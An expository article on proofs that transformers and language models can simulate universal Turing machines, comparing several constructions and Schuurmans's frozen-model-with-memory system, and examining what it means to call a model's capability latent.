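# Transformers as universal computers, and what it means to call a capability latent

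## Turing machines, language models and the idea of a latent capability

Large language models are computer programs that continue a piece of text, and nearly all of them run on a type of neural network called a transformer. Theorists have proved that, under certain assumptions, such a system can carry out any computation if given the right text. When a model does badly at a task and then does well after a change of wording or a little extra training, AI researchers often say that it had a *latent capability*, meaning that the skill was already in the model but did not show by default. The proofs complicate this claim, because if the right text can make the model carry out any computation, it is hard to say which skills the claim would exclude.

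### Turing machines and universality

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) set out to show that some problems in logic cannot be solved by any rote method. He needed an exact account of what a person does when calculating by rote, so he described an imaginary device, which logicians soon called a Turing machine. It works on a tape, an endless row of squares with one symbol in each. At any moment the machine is in one of a finite number of states and scans one square. For each combination of state and symbol, a transition rule fixes which symbol the machine writes in the square, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. Together, the rules form a function δ: Q × Σ → Σ × {L, R} × Q, where Q is the set of states and Σ is the set of symbols.

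The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* has an example that needs only two rules:

| State | Symbol scanned | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | 0 | 0 | right | q2 |
| q2 | 0 | 1 | right | q1 |

If this machine starts in state q1 on a tape full of 0s, it writes a 0, moves right and enters q2. In q2 it reads another 0, replaces it with a 1, moves right and returns to q1. It repeats these steps forever, filling the tape with 010101 and so on.

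That machine can run only one algorithm. Turing noticed that a list of rules is itself a string of symbols, so one machine's rules can be written on another machine's tape. In his notation, a state becomes the letter D followed by As (one for q1, two for q2), and a symbol becomes D followed by Cs (none for 0, one for 1). With R for a move to the right, the first rule above becomes DADDRDAA and the second becomes DAADDCRDA. A *universal Turing machine* starts with a description of another machine in this notation on one stretch of its tape. On another stretch, it keeps a running record of the described machine's tape contents, scanned square and state. At each step, the universal machine searches the description for the rule that fits the latest entry in the record, then writes the resulting entry. It only searches, compares and copies, but it can run any algorithm when given the right description.

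A universal machine can be very simple. The one used in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) has 15 states and two symbols, so its complete rule table has 30 entries. Universality is therefore a poor measure of how sophisticated a device is, since almost everything interesting about a particular computation is in the description on the tape.

The phrase "any algorithm" relies on the Church-Turing thesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a method is "effective" if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, and could be carried out by a person with pencil and paper and without any insight. The thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every such method. Nobody can prove this as a theorem, because "without insight" is an informal idea.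 The best-known evidence for it is that Alonzo Church independently arrived at a very different-looking definition that covers exactly the same functions.

Even a universal machine cannot solve every problem. Turing proved that no machine can decide, for every machine, whether that machine will ever print a given symbol. The definition of "computable" also sets no limit on tape or time, so it includes calculations that would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

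Without the endless tape, a Turing machine has a fixed amount of memory and can be in only a finite number of states. Computer scientists call such a device a *finite automaton*. Suppose one with N states has to check that every opening bracket in a text has a closing one. If it reads more than N opening brackets in a row, it must return to an earlier state. A shorter run of brackets and a longer one then leave it in the same state, so it treats both the same way and will get one of them wrong. Strictly speaking, a laptop is a finite automaton too. People call it a general-purpose computer because they imagine adding storage whenever a program runs out, and universality results about language models need a similar assumption.

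### How a language model responds to text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a string of tokens, it scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The scores depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Developers set the weights in pre-training by running the model over trillions of tokens of text and adjusting them a little at a time so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

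A surrounding program produces text by repeatedly running the model, picking a next token and appending it to the string. In *greedy decoding* the program always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt (the text a user supplies) always leads to the same continuation. The usual alternative is to draw tokens at random according to their probabilities.

The model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, its *context window*. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), has 175 billion weights and a window of 2,048 tokens. Frontier models now have windows from 128,000 tokens to more than a million, according to *RocketSmith* (2026), a paper on AI agents that help to build rockets. All of these windows are finite, and Schuurmans points out that any deterministic language model that reads strings of bounded length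 is equivalent to a finite automaton. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different texts that could fill GPT-3's window has about 9,600 digits, but it is still finite, and a deterministic model has a fixed response to each text.

Developers have two main ways to get a finished model to do something new. In *fine-tuning*, they resume training on examples of the task, typically thousands or more, which changes the weights. In *in-context learning*, they leave the weights alone and put an instruction, some worked examples, or both into the prompt. Brown and colleagues tried this on a large scale with GPT-3. Without any change to its weights, the model got 64.3% of the questions right on a trivia benchmark called TriviaQA when given only an instruction, 68.0% with one example in the prompt and 71.2% with several.

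Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, give a definition that makes the difference easy to see. The model's answer to a query x is

ŷ = argmax over y in Y of f_M(y, C, x)

Here Y is the set of candidate answers, f_M is the score that the model M assigns to a candidate, and C is the context, which contains the instruction and examples. In-context learning changes C, whereas fine-tuning changes M.

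### Do prompts bring skills out or put them in?

The formula does not specify where a new skill comes from. Brown and colleagues note in a footnote that their terms leave open whether the model learns new tasks from scratch or recognizes patterns from its training. Many later researchers have taken a side. A popular view is that the model acquires the skill in pre-training, and that a prompt or brief further training only brings it out.

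Some evidence for this view comes from changes to the prompt. Early large models did badly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. When researchers added examples to the prompt that spelled out the intermediate steps, accuracy rose from 16% to 47%, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues recount in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Even smaller interventions can work. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing just the first two tokens of each response from a model that had only been pre-trained could bring its performance close to that of a version with additional reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good answers. A model can hardly learn to reason from two tokens, so most of what produced the better answers must already have been in the weights. This is the intuition behind the word "latent", and it is reasonable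 in cases like this one.

Van Duijn and colleagues, whose book is a textbook for a graduate course, extend the idea to in-context learning in general. A user who supplies examples, they write, conditions the model to "activate the correct part of the large amount of knowledge" in its parameters. On this account examples work as a selector. (Elsewhere the book insists that in-context learning really is learning, since the model gets its answer from the examples, and it does not try to reconcile the two descriptions.)

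Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024), in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, start from the same phenomenon but argue in the opposite direction. They study "emergent abilities", which are skills that large models have, that smaller ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted from the smaller models' performance. These skills are a safety concern because a larger model might have a dangerous one that nobody foresaw. Lu and colleagues suspected that in-context learning explained most of them. They tested 20 models on 22 tasks, 14 of which earlier work had classed as emergent, both with five worked examples in the prompt and with none.

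The critical test used four GPT models, from the small GPT-2 to the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. They were given no examples and had no instruction tuning (fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses). Under those conditions, only two of the 22 tasks clearly met the definition of emergence. One concerned the grammar of nonsense words, and the other was a quiz on Hindu knowledge, which requires recall but no reasoning. Two more tasks met the definition with scores less than 5% above guessing.

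The team then asked whether instruction tuning adds anything different in kind. They compared a small instruction-tuned model given no examples with a larger untuned model given examples. The two did better than chance on largely the same tasks, and clearly disagreed on five of the 21. Lu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning probably gives a model an easier way to use in-context learning. They see prompts as a form of training, so they consider success with a prompt no better evidence of an inherent ability than success after fine-tuning. They present the findings as "dispelling concerns over potential latent hazardous abilities". An earlier preprint contained a stronger claim, according to a forum post headed *Linkpost*, which quotes it as indicating "the complete lack of latent hazardous abilities in LLMs".

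The experiments are limited evidence against latent abilities. Without examples or instruction tuning, GPT-3 still beat chance on 13 of the 22 tasks, and on nine of those its success was predictable from the smaller models' scores. The tests mostly failed to find unpredictable jumps in ability. Concluding that the models have no latent abilities requires assuming that a skill which appears after five examples was not in the model before, and none of the study's measurements establish that. The conclusion also offers little reassurance about safety, since a user who wants dangerous help can type five examples. Lu and colleagues say that their conclusions also hold for GPT-4 and more complex models, but they inferred this rather than testing it.

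When a few examples make a model succeed at a task, some researchers conclude that it already had the knowledge, while others take its need for examples as a reason to deny this. One way to make progress is to find out what the examples contribute. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separate *task recognition*, where the examples show the model which familiar task it faces, from *task learning*, where the model picks up a new mapping from inputs to answers. They isolated recognition by giving the examples random labels, so that a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Even models with 350 million weights beat chance, and neither larger models nor more examples helped much. They isolated learning by replacing the labels with arbitrary characters such as numbers, randomly reassigned for each prompt. Small models did poorly, but accuracy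 rose with model size and the number of examples, and with 16 examples the largest GPT-3 model did as well as it did with the ordinary labels. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, later examined the insides of several models and traced the two effects to largely different attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another.

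The distinction is real, but it doesn't settle the argument about latency. In the second test the labels were new to the model, but the underlying task, such as telling praise from complaint, was not. Pan and colleagues concede that the model may be mapping the examples back to concepts from pre-training, and that one could call this "an advanced form of 'task recognition'". Tong, Zeng and Zhang note in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) that existing theory mostly explains in-context learning this way, as the identification of a task that pre-training already covered. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) places the composition of familiar relations between choosing a known routine and inferring an unfamiliar rule. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) counts such compositions as things that a model can "retrieve", alongside tasks that it saw in training and tasks that resemble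 them. This makes retrieval a very broad category, because every computation is a composition of simple steps, as the two-rule machine shows.

The universality results are the extreme case. Schuurmans showed that a language model with frozen weights and an external memory can simulate a universal Turing machine, and *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) shows the same without the external memory. For such a system, every computable behaviour has some prompt that produces it. The claim that the right prompt would bring out a skill is therefore true of every computable skill, including those nobody believes the model has, so no observation could show that a skill was not latent in this sense.

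## Transformers constructed to run any program given in the prompt

In most proofs that transformers can carry out any computation, theorists choose the weights themselves instead of training the network. They pick weights that make the network reproduce the steps of a Turing machine, then prove that it does so for every input. Such a proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would produce them.

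### Rebuilding a tape from past steps

A Turing machine can rewrite its tape, but a transformer can only add tokens to its output. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, addressed this with a network that outputs a record of every step of the simulated machine and works out what is on a tape square only when the machine returns to it.

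The method relies on attention. For each position in a text, an attention head computes a query, and it computes a key and a value for that position and every earlier one. Queries, keys and values are all lists of numbers. The head scores each key by how well it matches the query, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Ordinary transformers compute the weights with a function called softmax, which gives every position at least a little weight. Pérez and colleagues instead use *hard attention*, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position, or splits it equally among the positions tied for the highest score.

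In their construction, the output for each step contains the machine's state and the symbol it is scanning. The network produces the next output in three stages:

1. A small feed-forward network applies the transition rule, which gives the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move.
2. An attention layer combines all the moves so far, counting +1 for right and −1 for left, to find the square that the machine will scan next.
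3. Another attention layer finds the latest step at which the machine was on that square, and copies the symbol that it wrote there.

Suppose the machine wrote a 0 on square 5 at step 3, replaced it with a 1 at step 9, and returns to the square at step 20. The last stage picks out step 9 and copies the 1. If the machine has never visited the square, the network supplies a blank.

The network needs only one encoder layer, three decoder layers and vectors of 2|Q| + 4|Σ| + 11 numbers, where |Q| is the number of states and |Σ| the number of symbols. For a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols, like the one Schuurmans used, that is 49 numbers per vector.

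The proof makes strong assumptions. It needs exact arithmetic because attention computes averages, not sums, so the machine's position on the tape first appears as a fraction whose denominator grows with the number of steps. The network also needs numbers called positional encodings to distinguish every place in the record. At fixed precision there are only finitely many of these, so adding them is equivalent to giving a transformer without positional information a larger alphabet. Pérez and colleagues prove that a transformer without positional information gives the same output for any two texts with the same proportions of each symbol, such as "a" and "aa". They conclude that their transformers are not universal at fixed precision.

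Hard attention matters because softmax would blend the symbol from step 9 with the one from step 3 and everything else in the record. The output length also has to be unbounded, because a Turing machine may need any number of steps, while one pass through a fixed number of layers does a fixed number of operations in sequence. The network therefore has to keep generating, with its whole record available to attention.

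### One transformer for every program

Pérez and colleagues build the transition rules into the weights, so each Turing machine gets its own transformer. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, wanted a theorem about prompting, in which one model does many tasks. They prove that

∃Γ ∀φ ∃π_φ ∀x: readout(generate_Γ(π_φ · tokenize(x))) = φ(x)

For every computable function φ, there is a prompt π_φ that makes the same transformer Γ compute φ correctly on every input x. The function "tokenize" translates the input into tokens, and "readout" extracts the answer from the output.

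The order of the quantifiers is crucial. If the transformer could depend on the function, the theorem would be like the earlier one, and the prompt would be unnecessary. If the prompt could depend on the input, it could contain the answer. Qiu and colleagues point out that the existence of Γ is easy to deduce, because a universal Turing machine is a Turing machine and the 2019 construction therefore applies to it. They build Γ explicitly because the result is simpler and lets them calculate the resources a run needs.

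A prompt cannot easily contain an ordinary table of transition rules, because machines can have any number of states and the model's vocabulary is finite. Qiu and colleagues therefore invented a small programming language for a machine with two tapes, A and B, whose squares hold 0 or 1. A program is a numbered list of instructions. An instruction can move the head on either tape one square left or right, write a 0 or a 1 on the scanned square, jump to another instruction if that square holds a particular digit, or halt the machine. The prompt gives the distance of each jump as a row of plus or minus signs, so 23 different tokens are enough for every program, input and run.

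A three-instruction program illustrates the format. It moves right along tape A until it finds a 0:

| Number | Instruction | Tokens in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Move right on tape A | AR |
| 1 | If the scanned square on tape A holds 1, jump to instruction 0 | A? − @ |
| 2 | Halt | # |

The input also needs a code, since a 0 on the tape could be either data or a blank. Each input 0 becomes 10 and each input 1 becomes 11, which leaves 00 to mean blank. For the input 1, tape A therefore starts with 11 followed by blanks. The transformer generates "AR" for the first move, then "= − @" because the jump condition holds and the program goes back one instruction. It generates "AR" again, then "/" because the machine has now reached a 0 and the condition fails. The next instruction is to halt, so the transformer outputs a colon, the answer 1 and an end marker. (This program leaves the tape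 alone, so its answer is always its input.)

The generated text is a *chain of thought*, the intermediate tokens that a model produces before its answer. Here it is a complete record of the run. To choose the next token, the transformer works out from this record which instruction comes next, which square the machine is scanning on each tape, and what the machine last wrote there. The input needs no separate treatment because the tokenizer presents it as the record of an imaginary earlier run that wrote the input on tape A and then jumped to instruction 0.

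All of this requires sums, which attention does not supply directly. If s is the sum of the moves up to position i, attention can compute s/(i+1) and 1/(i+1). The transformer then rescales this pair of numbers to length 1, which gives

(s, 1) / √(s² + 1)

The factor i+1 has disappeared. Two of these vectors have a dot product of exactly 1 if their sums are equal, and less than 1 otherwise. The transformer can therefore find earlier visits to a square by selecting the highest dot product. Its weights take only the values 0, ½, 1, 2 and 3. One of the paper's example programs checks whether brackets balance, which no finite automaton can do for texts of every length.

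### What a run costs

If a Turing machine computes a function in t steps, Γ needs at most a constant multiple of t log t chain-of-thought tokens, written O(t log t). The logarithm comes from simulating any number of tapes with two, so it disappears for machines that have only two tapes. The constant depends on the program. The record spells out the distance of each jump, so a single jump can take almost as many tokens as the prompt contains.

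The arithmetic needs O(log(n + t)) bits of precision, where n is the length of the input. As the record grows, the gap between the best and second-best attention scores shrinks. For a total length of I tokens, the proof guarantees a gap on the order of 1/I⁵. With a million tokens, that could be as small as 10⁻³⁰, which takes about 100 bits to resolve, whereas practical models round their internal numbers to 16 or even 8 bits.

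Long chains of thought are probably unavoidable for hard problems. Qiu and colleagues cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer limited to O(log n) intermediate tokens on an input of length n can solve only problems that a Turing machine can solve with logarithmic memory. If a standard conjecture holds, such a transformer can't determine whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. Transformers can solve every problem that Turing machines solve in polynomial time if the number of intermediate tokens can grow polynomially with n.

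### Three ways the theorem could have been trivial

Qiu and colleagues rule out two trivial explanations for their result. The first is memorization, where the weights store every function. This is impossible because there are infinitely many computable functions and Γ has finitely many parameters, each with finitely many bits. The second is self-answering, where the prompt lists the answer to every input. A finite prompt cannot list answers to infinitely many inputs.

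The last possibility, which they call tautology, is that Γ just repeats its input while "tokenize" or "readout" does the computation. But "tokenize" runs in time proportional to the length of the input, and "readout" in time proportional to the length of the output. By the time hierarchy theorem, some computable functions need more time than that.

The checks succeed, but they don't rule out a prompt that contains the entire algorithm, and the construction relies on such prompts. Someone has to write the bracket-checking program, and Γ only executes it. The argument against self-answering also requires infinitely many inputs. For a benchmark with 1,000 questions, a long enough prompt could list all the answers.

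### Weakening the assumptions

Both constructions need a context window that holds the whole record and numerical precision that grows with the record. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that such proofs do not establish that any fixed transformer is universal. They say that if longer inputs require a longer window or more precise numbers, the theorem describes a family of models. They compare this to designing a different electronic circuit for each input length, so that no single circuit is universal.

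This is a fair description of deployed models, whose windows and precision are fixed, but it is a little too strict for Γ, whose weights stay the same at every length. Giving Γ more room is more like adding storage to a laptop than training a new model.

Researchers have since removed some of the assumptions, usually by accepting a drawback elsewhere. In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) keep the number of parameters and their precision constant. They treat the context window as a queue through which the tape's contents circulate. At each step, the oldest token drops out and a new one joins the end. The window then only has to be as long as the memory the computation uses, which can be far less than its number of steps. They prove that a window of length s(n) gives these transformers exactly the power of a Turing machine with memory proportional to s(n),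 provided s(n) is at least n. The simulation is slower, at O(t · s) tokens, and still uses hard attention.

Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, replace hard attention with softmax. Softmax is bad at singling out one past step but good at counting, so they simulate a machine whose memory consists of a few counters. To check whether a text has an even number of a's, for example, the transformer repeatedly generates a token that means "subtract 2" until the number of a's minus twice the number of those tokens reaches zero. If the text has four a's, this takes two tokens, but if it has three, the count skips past zero and the transformer rejects the text. For arbitrary inputs the construction also needs a special positional encoding, which is the same for every program, and it multiplies attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length.

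Jiang and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on five arithmetic tasks, such as recognizing primes. With the encoding, models trained on binary inputs of up to 100 symbols scored 100% on inputs of 201 to 300 symbols, compared with 0% without it. This is encouraging evidence that training can find such algorithms, but only for one task at a time. None of the experiments involved training a model to run whatever program it receives.

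In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Brösamle and Eckstein come closer to ordinary hardware. They use softmax and round the internal numbers, but let the network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the longest run it has to handle. A common 16-bit format is then precise enough for contexts of around 10³⁸ tokens.

The table compares the constructions, where t is the number of steps the simulated machine takes, s is its memory and n is the length of the input. The figures for Pérez and colleagues come from their 2021 journal version, as Qiu and colleagues report them, and those for Jiang and colleagues come from Brösamle and Eckstein's comparison.

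| Construction | Attention | Precision in bits | Tokens generated | Other things that must grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | hard | O(log(n + t)) | O(t) | window |
| Qiu and colleagues | hard | O(log(n + t)) | O(t log t) | window |
| Li and Wang | hard | constant | O(t · s) | window, with s only |
| Jiang and colleagues | softmax | O(t) | exponential in t | window |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | softmax | O(log log t) | O(t + n) | window, depth and width |

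Something grows in every row, and a negative result helps to explain why. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot do arithmetic on expressions of every length, however long its chain of thought. They also consider softmax transformers with unlimited precision. In a text of n tokens, changing one token before the last can alter the final output by at most

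C (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where L is the number of layers and C depends only on the transformer. As the text gets longer, this shrinks towards zero, although a single changed digit can change the correct answer completely. Jiang and colleagues escape the bound because their attention scores grow with the length of the text, and the proof assumes that scores stay within fixed limits.

Qiao and colleagues add that training has probability zero of producing a transformer that does arithmetic perfectly at every length. They assume that training yields a continuous spread of possible weights and that only a limited number of chains of thought are acceptable for each input. Because the result requires perfection over infinitely many lengths, a model would count as a failure even if its first mistake came on an expression with a trillion digits.

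### What a prefix cannot change

These constructions put a general-purpose interpreter in the weights. An existing model may not have one, and there are limits to how far a prompt can make up for that. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) studied prefixes, which are vectors that developers place before the input and can adjust directly. A prefix can therefore do at least as much as a prompt made of words.

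Suppose that position i gives position j the attention weight A_ij, and that after the addition of a one-vector prefix it gives the prefix the weight a_i. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so the others all shrink by the same factor:

A′_ij = (1 − a_i) A_ij

The prefix doesn't change the relative attention weights of the input words, so a word that had twice the weight of another still does. It only pulls the head's output towards a fixed vector, changing it from o_i to a_i v + (1 − a_i) o_i, where v is the prefix's value and a_i is the attention weight on the prefix. Later layers receive altered inputs, so their attention can shift, but only as a result of such pulls. Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prefix can bring out skills that a model already has, but may fail on a new task that requires a new attention pattern.

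Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar conclusion from probability theory. They treat a trained model as a predictor that starts from the mix of tasks in its training data and uses the prompt as evidence about which task it faces. For some target tasks, no prompt is optimal, and optimal performance requires changing the weights.

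In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), Petrov and colleagues prove that a frozen transformer with suitable weights can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, given the right prefix. According to *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a single attention head is enough, and for functions from sequences to sequences the number of layers grows in proportion to the sequence length.

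The two results are compatible because the second lets the theorists choose the weights. With the weights they choose, attention compares the input with each prefix vector and blends the values stored there. The prefix works like a table of the function's values, and the network interpolates between them. This is close to the self-answering that Qiu and colleagues ruled out, but it works here because a continuous function on a bounded range can be approximated from a finite table. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove a related result for a single attention layer with random weights, so the weights need not come from training.

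The claim that some transformer is universal is therefore about what the architecture permits. Training produces one setting of the weights, and these proofs give no reason to expect that setting to run programs. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not imply that a transformer would learn to do so, and Brösamle and Eckstein note that transformers are hard to train even on tasks that a finite automaton can do. To find out whether a trained model such as GPT-3 can run arbitrary programs, researchers have to study that model's own weights and behaviour. Schuurmans took this approach with a frozen language model and an external memory.

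## A frozen language model with an external memory

Schuurmans used Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model with 540 billion weights that had been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Without changing the weights, he connected the model to an *external memory*, which a surrounding program reads from and writes to between calls to the model. He showed that the combined system can carry out every step of a universal Turing machine. The model's weights came from Google's earlier training for other purposes and were not picked by hand.

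### The stored-instruction loop

The system copies the design of an ordinary computer, which keeps its instructions and its data in the same memory. The language model takes the place of the processor. The memory is a list of names, each with a value, which can be a piece of text or a whole number. The value stored under the name `op` is always the next prompt. A short Python program repeats the following cycle:

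1. It fetches the text stored under `op`.
2. Wherever this text contains an expression like `@[x]`, it splices in the value stored under the name x.
3. It sends the resulting prompt to the model and receives a reply.
4. Wherever the reply contains an expression like `%[x]`, it splices in the value stored under x.
5. It searches the reply for assignments such as `x="1"` and increments such as `x+=1`, and changes the memory accordingly.
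6. It stops if `op` now contains the word "halt", and otherwise starts again.

The part of the program that does the searching and splicing is the parser. It uses *regular expressions*, which are patterns that match text of a particular form. Each call to the model is separate, so the model has no access to earlier prompts or replies. However, its reply can affect what happens later by putting a different prompt in `op`.

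### A universal machine with 15 states

Schuurmans needed a universal machine with as few rules as possible. He chose U15,2, one of the machines that Neary and Woods (2009), in *Four Small Universal Turing Machines*, introduced. It has 15 states, called A to O, and its only symbols are 0 and 1, with 0 doubling as the blank. No smaller universal machine with one tape and two symbols was known at the time. It starts in state A, and these are all its rules:

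| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 0, right, B | write 1, right, A |
| B | write 1, right, C | write 1, right, A |
| C | write 0, left, G | write 0, left, E |
| D | write 0, left, F | write 1, left, E |
| E | write 1, right, A | write 1, left, D |
| F | write 1, left, D | write 1, left, D |
| G | write 0, left, H | write 1, left, G |
| H | write 1, left, I | write 1, left, G |
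| I | write 0, right, A | write 1, left, J |
| J | write 1, left, K | halt |
| K | write 0, right, L | write 1, right, N |
| L | write 0, right, M | write 1, right, L |
| M | write 0, left, B | write 1, right, L |
| N | write 0, left, C | write 0, right, O |
| O | write 0, right, N | write 1, right, N |

(The 2023 paper's table has the machine moving right when it reads 0 in state G. This looks like a misprint, since the paper's own prompt for state G moves left, and so does the table in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*.)

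To run an algorithm on U15,2, someone first has to encode the algorithm and its input as a row of 0s and 1s on the tape. The machine is slow. Neary and Woods proved that it simulates other Turing machines in polynomial time, but the bound for machines of this kind is on the order of t⁶ steps to simulate t steps. For a thousand-step computation, that bound is around 10¹⁸ steps, and Schuurmans's system calls the language model once per step.

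Earlier versions of the work instead used Rule 110, a row of cells that repeatedly change according to their neighbours' values. Rule 110 is also universal, but only if the row starts out filled with an endlessly repeating pattern. Schuurmans found U15,2 more convincing because it needs only a finite starting text.

### One transition, from prompt to updated memory

Schuurmans wrote a prompt for each of the 15 states and stored it under the state's letter. Each square of the tape is a memory location named by a number, and `i` holds the number of the square the machine is scanning.

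Suppose that the machine is in state A, that it is scanning square 42, and that this square contains a 0. According to the table, it should write a 0, move right and enter state B. At this point `op` contains the prompt for state A, which has three lines:

| Line of the stored prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `@[boot]result = " op="%[B]" %[i]="0" i+=1 "` | Inserts some worked examples, then sets the result to the rule for reading 0 |
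| `if @[@[i]]==1 then result = " op="%[A]" %[i]="1" i+=1 "` | Changes the result to the rule for reading 1 if the scanned symbol is 1 |
| `$result` | Requests the final value of the result |

The program replaces `@[boot]` with 13 solved examples of the same kind of puzzle, which are the same for every state. It then deals with `@[@[i]]` from the inside out. The inner part becomes 42, which leaves `@[42]`, and this becomes 0, the symbol on square 42. The second line now begins `if 0==1`. That condition is false, so the result from the first line should stand, and the model correctly replies:

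`" op="%[B]" %[i]="0" i+=1 "`

The program replaces `%[B]` with the whole text of the prompt for state B, and `%[i]` with 42. It then makes three changes to the memory:

| Name | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| `op` | prompt for state A | prompt for state B |
| `42` | 0 | 0 |
| `i` | 42 | 43 |

The machine has written a 0 over another 0, moved right and entered state B. In the next cycle, the program fetches the prompt for state B and looks up the symbol on square 43. If the machine has never visited that square, the program creates it with a 0 in it, so the tape grows as the machine reaches new squares.

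### Why 29 checks cover every possible run

The number 42 never appeared in the model's prompt. The program used it to look up a symbol before the call and filled it in again afterward. The prompt therefore depends only on the machine's state and the symbol it is scanning, not on its position, the rest of the tape or how long the run has lasted.

With 15 states and two symbols, there are at most 30 different prompts. State F has the same rule for both symbols, so its prompt has no "if" line, and the total is 29. A run of a billion steps repeats these 29 prompts. Schuurmans sent each of them to the model once, and every reply was correct.

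The rest of the proof is by induction on the number of steps. Before the first step, the memory matches the Turing machine, with the same symbols on the tape, the same square under the head and the same state. If they match before a given step, the program must send one of the 29 prompts. The model gives the reply that Schuurmans checked, and the program changes the memory in the same way that the rule changes the machine, so they still match after the step. They therefore match after any number of steps, for any starting tape.

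Cui and colleagues describe the 29 checks as experimental evidence, and point out that Schuurmans gives no constructive proof of how a transformer performs these operations. They are right, but the theorem doesn't need such a proof, because only 29 inputs are relevant and trying them all establishes what the model does on each one. The checks don't show how the model arrives at its replies, or whether it would still be right if someone changed the wording slightly.

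The proof does need three assumptions:

- **Greedy decoding.** Schuurmans set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens, to zero. His 2024 paper with Hanjun Dai and Francesco Zanini adds that any other random seeds that affect the output must also stay fixed.
- **Perfect repetition.** The model has to give the same reply to a prompt on the billionth call as it did in the check. Nothing in the loop would detect a wrong symbol, so a single error could ruin everything after it, which matters a great deal for long runs on real systems.
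- **Unlimited memory.** The memory has to have room for every square that the machine visits, and for the number in `i`, which can also grow without limit.

The last assumption applies to laptops too, but the first two are specific to language models. Those two are reasonable in a mathematical argument about a fixed function, but they may not hold for a model that a company serves to customers.

### How brittle the model was

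Schuurmans reports that it was hard to get 29 correct replies. Some of the large language models he considered did not succeed, and the prompts took effort to engineer even for the one that did. They are cryptic because compactness "seemed essential" for correct replies. The model sometimes had trouble assigning values to variables, but conditionals were by far the biggest problem. He could not get it to handle instructions of the form "if X then Y, else Z" reliably, so each prompt states the rule for reading 0 as a default and then overrides it with a plain "if X then Y".

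The same weakness affected the choice of machine. Neary and Woods also found a universal machine with six states and four symbols, which would have needed fewer prompts. But each state would have required a series of three conditionals, and Schuurmans could make this work only by adding extra states so that each prompt had only one conditional.

These difficulties don't affect the proof, which needs only one model and one set of prompts that work, but they show how little we can infer from it about the model's general ability to follow programs. A person who could follow "if-then" but not "if-then-else" could operate a universal machine by this method, yet would not seem to understand conditionals very well.

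Schuurmans expected better models to reduce such problems. A more recent experiment suggests that such a loop can be useful in practice, though far from perfect. Qiao and colleagues gave several models 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operators each. The models had to answer either in a single call or through a loop, in which one call chose the next operation and another calculated it, while ordinary code fetched the numbers and wrote each result back into the expression. The code did no arithmetic and gave no feedback on whether a step was correct. With GLM4.5-air, the loop raised accuracy from 72.92% to 83.38% overall, and by 35 percentage points on expressions with 30 operators. On short expressions it sometimes did no better or even did worse, because one wrong step made the whole answer wrong. Of the 216 expressions that the loop got wrong, 90 failed because the model's output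 was cut off or in the wrong format.

### What the model, the memory and the parser each contribute

Three parts make up Schuurmans's system, and the universality belongs to the combination.

The language model contributes a small conditional lookup. Each prompt contains every reply that could be correct for that state, usually two, and the model has to pick one by checking whether a digit is 1. Of the 29 test cases, 13 appear word for word, with their answers, among the solved examples the model is given, so it could get them right by copying. For the other 16, it has to apply the pattern to a new combination of letters and digits. Some other models lacked this skill, but a table with 30 entries could do the same job.

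The model's input also never contains the algorithm that the system is running. When the system sorts a list, the sorting algorithm is encoded on the tape in 0s and 1s, and the model receives one of those digits per call. The 15 stored prompts are the same whether the system is sorting a list or testing whether a number is prime. In the proof by Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, the transformer's prompt contains the whole program.

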